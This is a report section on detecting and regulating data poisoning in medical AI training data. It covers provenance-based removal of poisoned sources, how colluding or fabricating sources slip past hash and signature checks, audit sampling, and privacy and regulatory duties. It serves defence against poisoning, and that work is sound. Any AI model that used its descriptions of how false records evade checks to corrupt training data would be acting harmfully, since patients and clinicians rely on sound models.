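In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues first measured how much a model changes when it loses a group of trusted records. They then discarded a group only if removing it improved the model by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted records, this defence could help even when 70% of the devices were dishonest. But if the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest groups would still exceed the limit. In a consortium of 50 honest hospitals, about eight would be falsely accused, so the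 consortium would want a stricter limit.

A second version of the method needs no trusted records. It splits all the data into a training half and a test half, and removes the group being checked from both. In a small simulation, removing a dishonest source from the training half alone made accuracy appear to fall from 82% to 78%, because the source's false records were still in the test half. Removing it from both raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. On the handwritten digits, this version helped only when less than 25% of the data was false. Colluding sources could also hide each other or make an honest source look dishonest. The researchers suggest rechecking the other sources each time the method discards one, which takes much more computing.

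A hospital would be a harder case than these devices. Each dishonest device in the tests sent only false data, whereas one employee's fabricated records would be mixed in with thousands of genuine ones. Discarding all of the hospital's records could make the model worse, in which case the method would keep them, including the false ones. Grouping records by user account or by week should work better, if the system stores those details. The tests measured accuracy, but the method also works with other measures, such as sensitivity.

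*Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach, and IBM applied for a patent on it. There appears to be no published test of it on clinical records.

### A true history of a false record

Provenance shows where a record came from and whether it has changed, but not whether the original entry was true. If an employee invents a patient and enters the record from her own account, the source, author and time are all correct. The signature is valid, and the hash matches because nobody has altered the record since.

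The follow-up by Baracaldo and colleagues gives the example of a factory manager who wants lenient pollution rules and releases a chemical beside an air-quality sensor at a misleading moment. The sensor would sign a real measurement, and nobody could fake its origin, but a model trained on the measurement would learn something false.

The word "preventing" in the Microsoft paper's title needs qualifying, because the system would expose only changes made after the dataset's creator calculated the hashes. False records already in the dataset would pass the same check as genuine ones. Likewise, a hash of the Kaggle stroke table could prove that two researchers had used the same file, but not that any of the patients existed.

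*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of the stored memories that AI agents consult, separates the problem of whether a system can label the origin of information correctly from the problem of how much a correct label helps when the information itself is bad. It also discusses Louck's proof that such a system has to attach the origin when the information is written. In Louck's solution, information can gain a higher level of trust only after corroboration.

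Proposals for medical data also need more than a secure log. Dominy reports that Felix Ritchie, who developed a framework for data access called the Five Safes, wants a register of validated, ethical datasets. In one possible workflow, medical experts would collect the data, an independent service would certify them, and a registry would protect them with a blockchain, a type of shared ledger. Journals would refuse papers without a certificate. Protection against invented patients would come mostly from the certification, because the blockchain could only preserve what the certifiers had approved.

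### Checking the first entry

Clinical trials check first entries through source data verification, in which a monitor working for the sponsor compares the reported data with the original documents, such as the patient's chart and the laboratory report. Checking every value is expensive, so international guidelines for trials allow sponsors to concentrate on the data that matter most.

Comparing trial forms with a clinic's charts is a good way to find copying mistakes, but it is weaker against fraud when the same people wrote both. In the asthma trial described earlier, a monitor who made this comparison might have found that the forms and charts agreed perfectly.

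A better check uses evidence that the record's author does not control. For a suspicious thyroid record, an auditor could look for the blood sample in the laboratory's own system, the thyroxine prescription at the pharmacy, or the patient. In the false-visit scenario, where real people describe invented illnesses, the appointment and the person would exist, so only an examination or a test could contradict the story. If a label depends on a doctor's judgement, no laboratory can confirm it, and another clinician has to read the file without seeing the label.

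Nobody could check every record this way, so auditors have to take a sample. If a share $r$ of the records is false and auditors check $s$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is about

$$1-(1-r)^s$$

In the example by Abtahi and colleagues, 250 false records make up 0.025% of a pool of a million but 1.25% of one hospital's data. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, auditors would have to check about 12,000 records from the pool, or about 240 from that hospital. They save work only if they know which hospital to examine, because 240 checks at each of 50 hospitals also total 12,000. Tracing and statistical screening are valuable because they can help auditors choose the hospital, even though they prove nothing by themselves. At clinic 12, where one record in ten was false, 29 checks would give the same 95% chance.

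The formula assumes that a check is always right, but patients change their names and move house, and laboratories lose files. If 2% of genuine records have no matching laboratory entry, a sample of 240 from that hospital would contain about five genuine records with no match and three fabricated ones. One missing blood sample is therefore a reason to look further, but 40 missing samples from one user account would be much harder to explain.

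### Does privacy law prevent an audit?

An audit like this compares identifiable records from many patients. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that two privacy laws, HIPAA in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU, hinder such audits. It describes a legal paradox in which investigators need evidence to justify an analysis but can only get that evidence from the analysis. However, it also calls the obstacles operational hurdles rather than "insurmountable legal barriers", and the laws themselves support this milder description.

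Abtahi and colleagues list HIPAA conditions such as approval by an ethics board, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements. These mainly concern research and sharing. Section 164.506 lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own "health care operations" without asking patients. Section 164.501 defines these operations to include quality assessment, patient safety activities and auditing, including fraud detection. It therefore seems fairly clear that a hospital may search its own files for invented patients, provided it uses no more information than necessary.

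Audits across several hospitals are harder. One hospital can share identifiable records for another's quality or fraud checks only if both have, or had, a relationship with the patient. Otherwise, they could agree to share a limited dataset that omits names and most other direct identifiers. Auditors could still look for odd patterns, but they would need the original hospital's help to trace a particular patient.

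The GDPR is more open to interpretation. Abtahi and colleagues read Articles 6, 9 and 22 as requiring explicit consent for automated analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects. But Article 22 concerns *decisions* about people based solely on automated processing, so it probably wouldn't cover a search that flags records for a human reviewer and affects only what goes into a training set.

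Consent is only one of several grounds for using health data under Article 9. Others cover the management of health services and high standards of quality and safety in health care, but they depend on EU or national law, so whether they apply can differ between countries. Abtahi and colleagues also cite "legitimate interests" under Article 6. Public authorities can't rely on that ground when carrying out their tasks, so many public hospitals would need a different one, such as a task in the public interest.

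According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recent amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias. A class-wide error can look like bias when it affects one group of patients, but it would be risky to assume that the amendments cover a general search for false records.

Privacy law also helps investigators, because a hospital that complies with it should already have some of the logs they need. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to protect the data from improper alteration. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including measures to protect the integrity of systems that process personal data.

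### Binding rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to guard against poisoning. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and these practices must cover the data's origin. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 explicitly mentions data poisoning and requires these providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

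Abtahi and colleagues criticize the Act for having no specific requirement for adversarial testing. Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test, but a provider that had never considered poisoning would find it hard to show that it complied.

These duties do not apply yet. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would usually include a classifier sold as a medical device. Until then, its manufacturer must still follow the EU's medical device rules, which require attention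 to information security but do not mention poisoned training data.

The European Health Data Space is also binding law. It entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing health data, including to train algorithms, apply only from March 2029. Organisations that hold the data will have to describe their datasets and state the source. Datasets collected with public funding will need a quality label covering documentation, accuracy, completeness and duplicates. People who receive access will work in secure computing environments that log their activity. The logs would help investigators trace misuse of the data after collection, but a false record from an ordinary clinic visit could still enter a properly described dataset.

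In the United States, some legal duties already apply, but they were not designed for training data. 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA rules require, such as data from drug trials. Systems that hold those records must keep time-stamped histories that preserve earlier entries when a record is changed. These histories are close to the provenance record described above, but the rule does not generally apply to the files a hospital keeps for ordinary care. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-connected devices to plan for security flaws and to give the FDA a list of software components, but it does not require a similar list of datasets.

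### Official advice

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, including the January 2025 draft, is advisory even when final, but a manufacturer that departs from it must still comply with the underlying law. Abtahi and colleagues say the FDA's existing approach mainly addresses gradual declines in performance. They want the agency to require tests of resistance to poisoning before a device goes on sale.

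NIST's taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary. It describes attacks and defences in common terms, which would help two hospitals recognise that they had suffered the same kind of incident. It does not set a level of protection that a hospital or manufacturer must reach.

The most practical advice on provenance is in *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend using reliable sources and recording the origin of data in a signed log whose existing entries can't be altered. They also advise checking hashes when data are stored or moved, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. The guidance covers AI in general, so it includes little on how to check a diagnosis.

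None of these rules or guides appears to require anyone to check a set number of training records against a laboratory, a pharmacy or the patient. A developer who wants such checks has to write them into the contracts with the clinics that supply the data.
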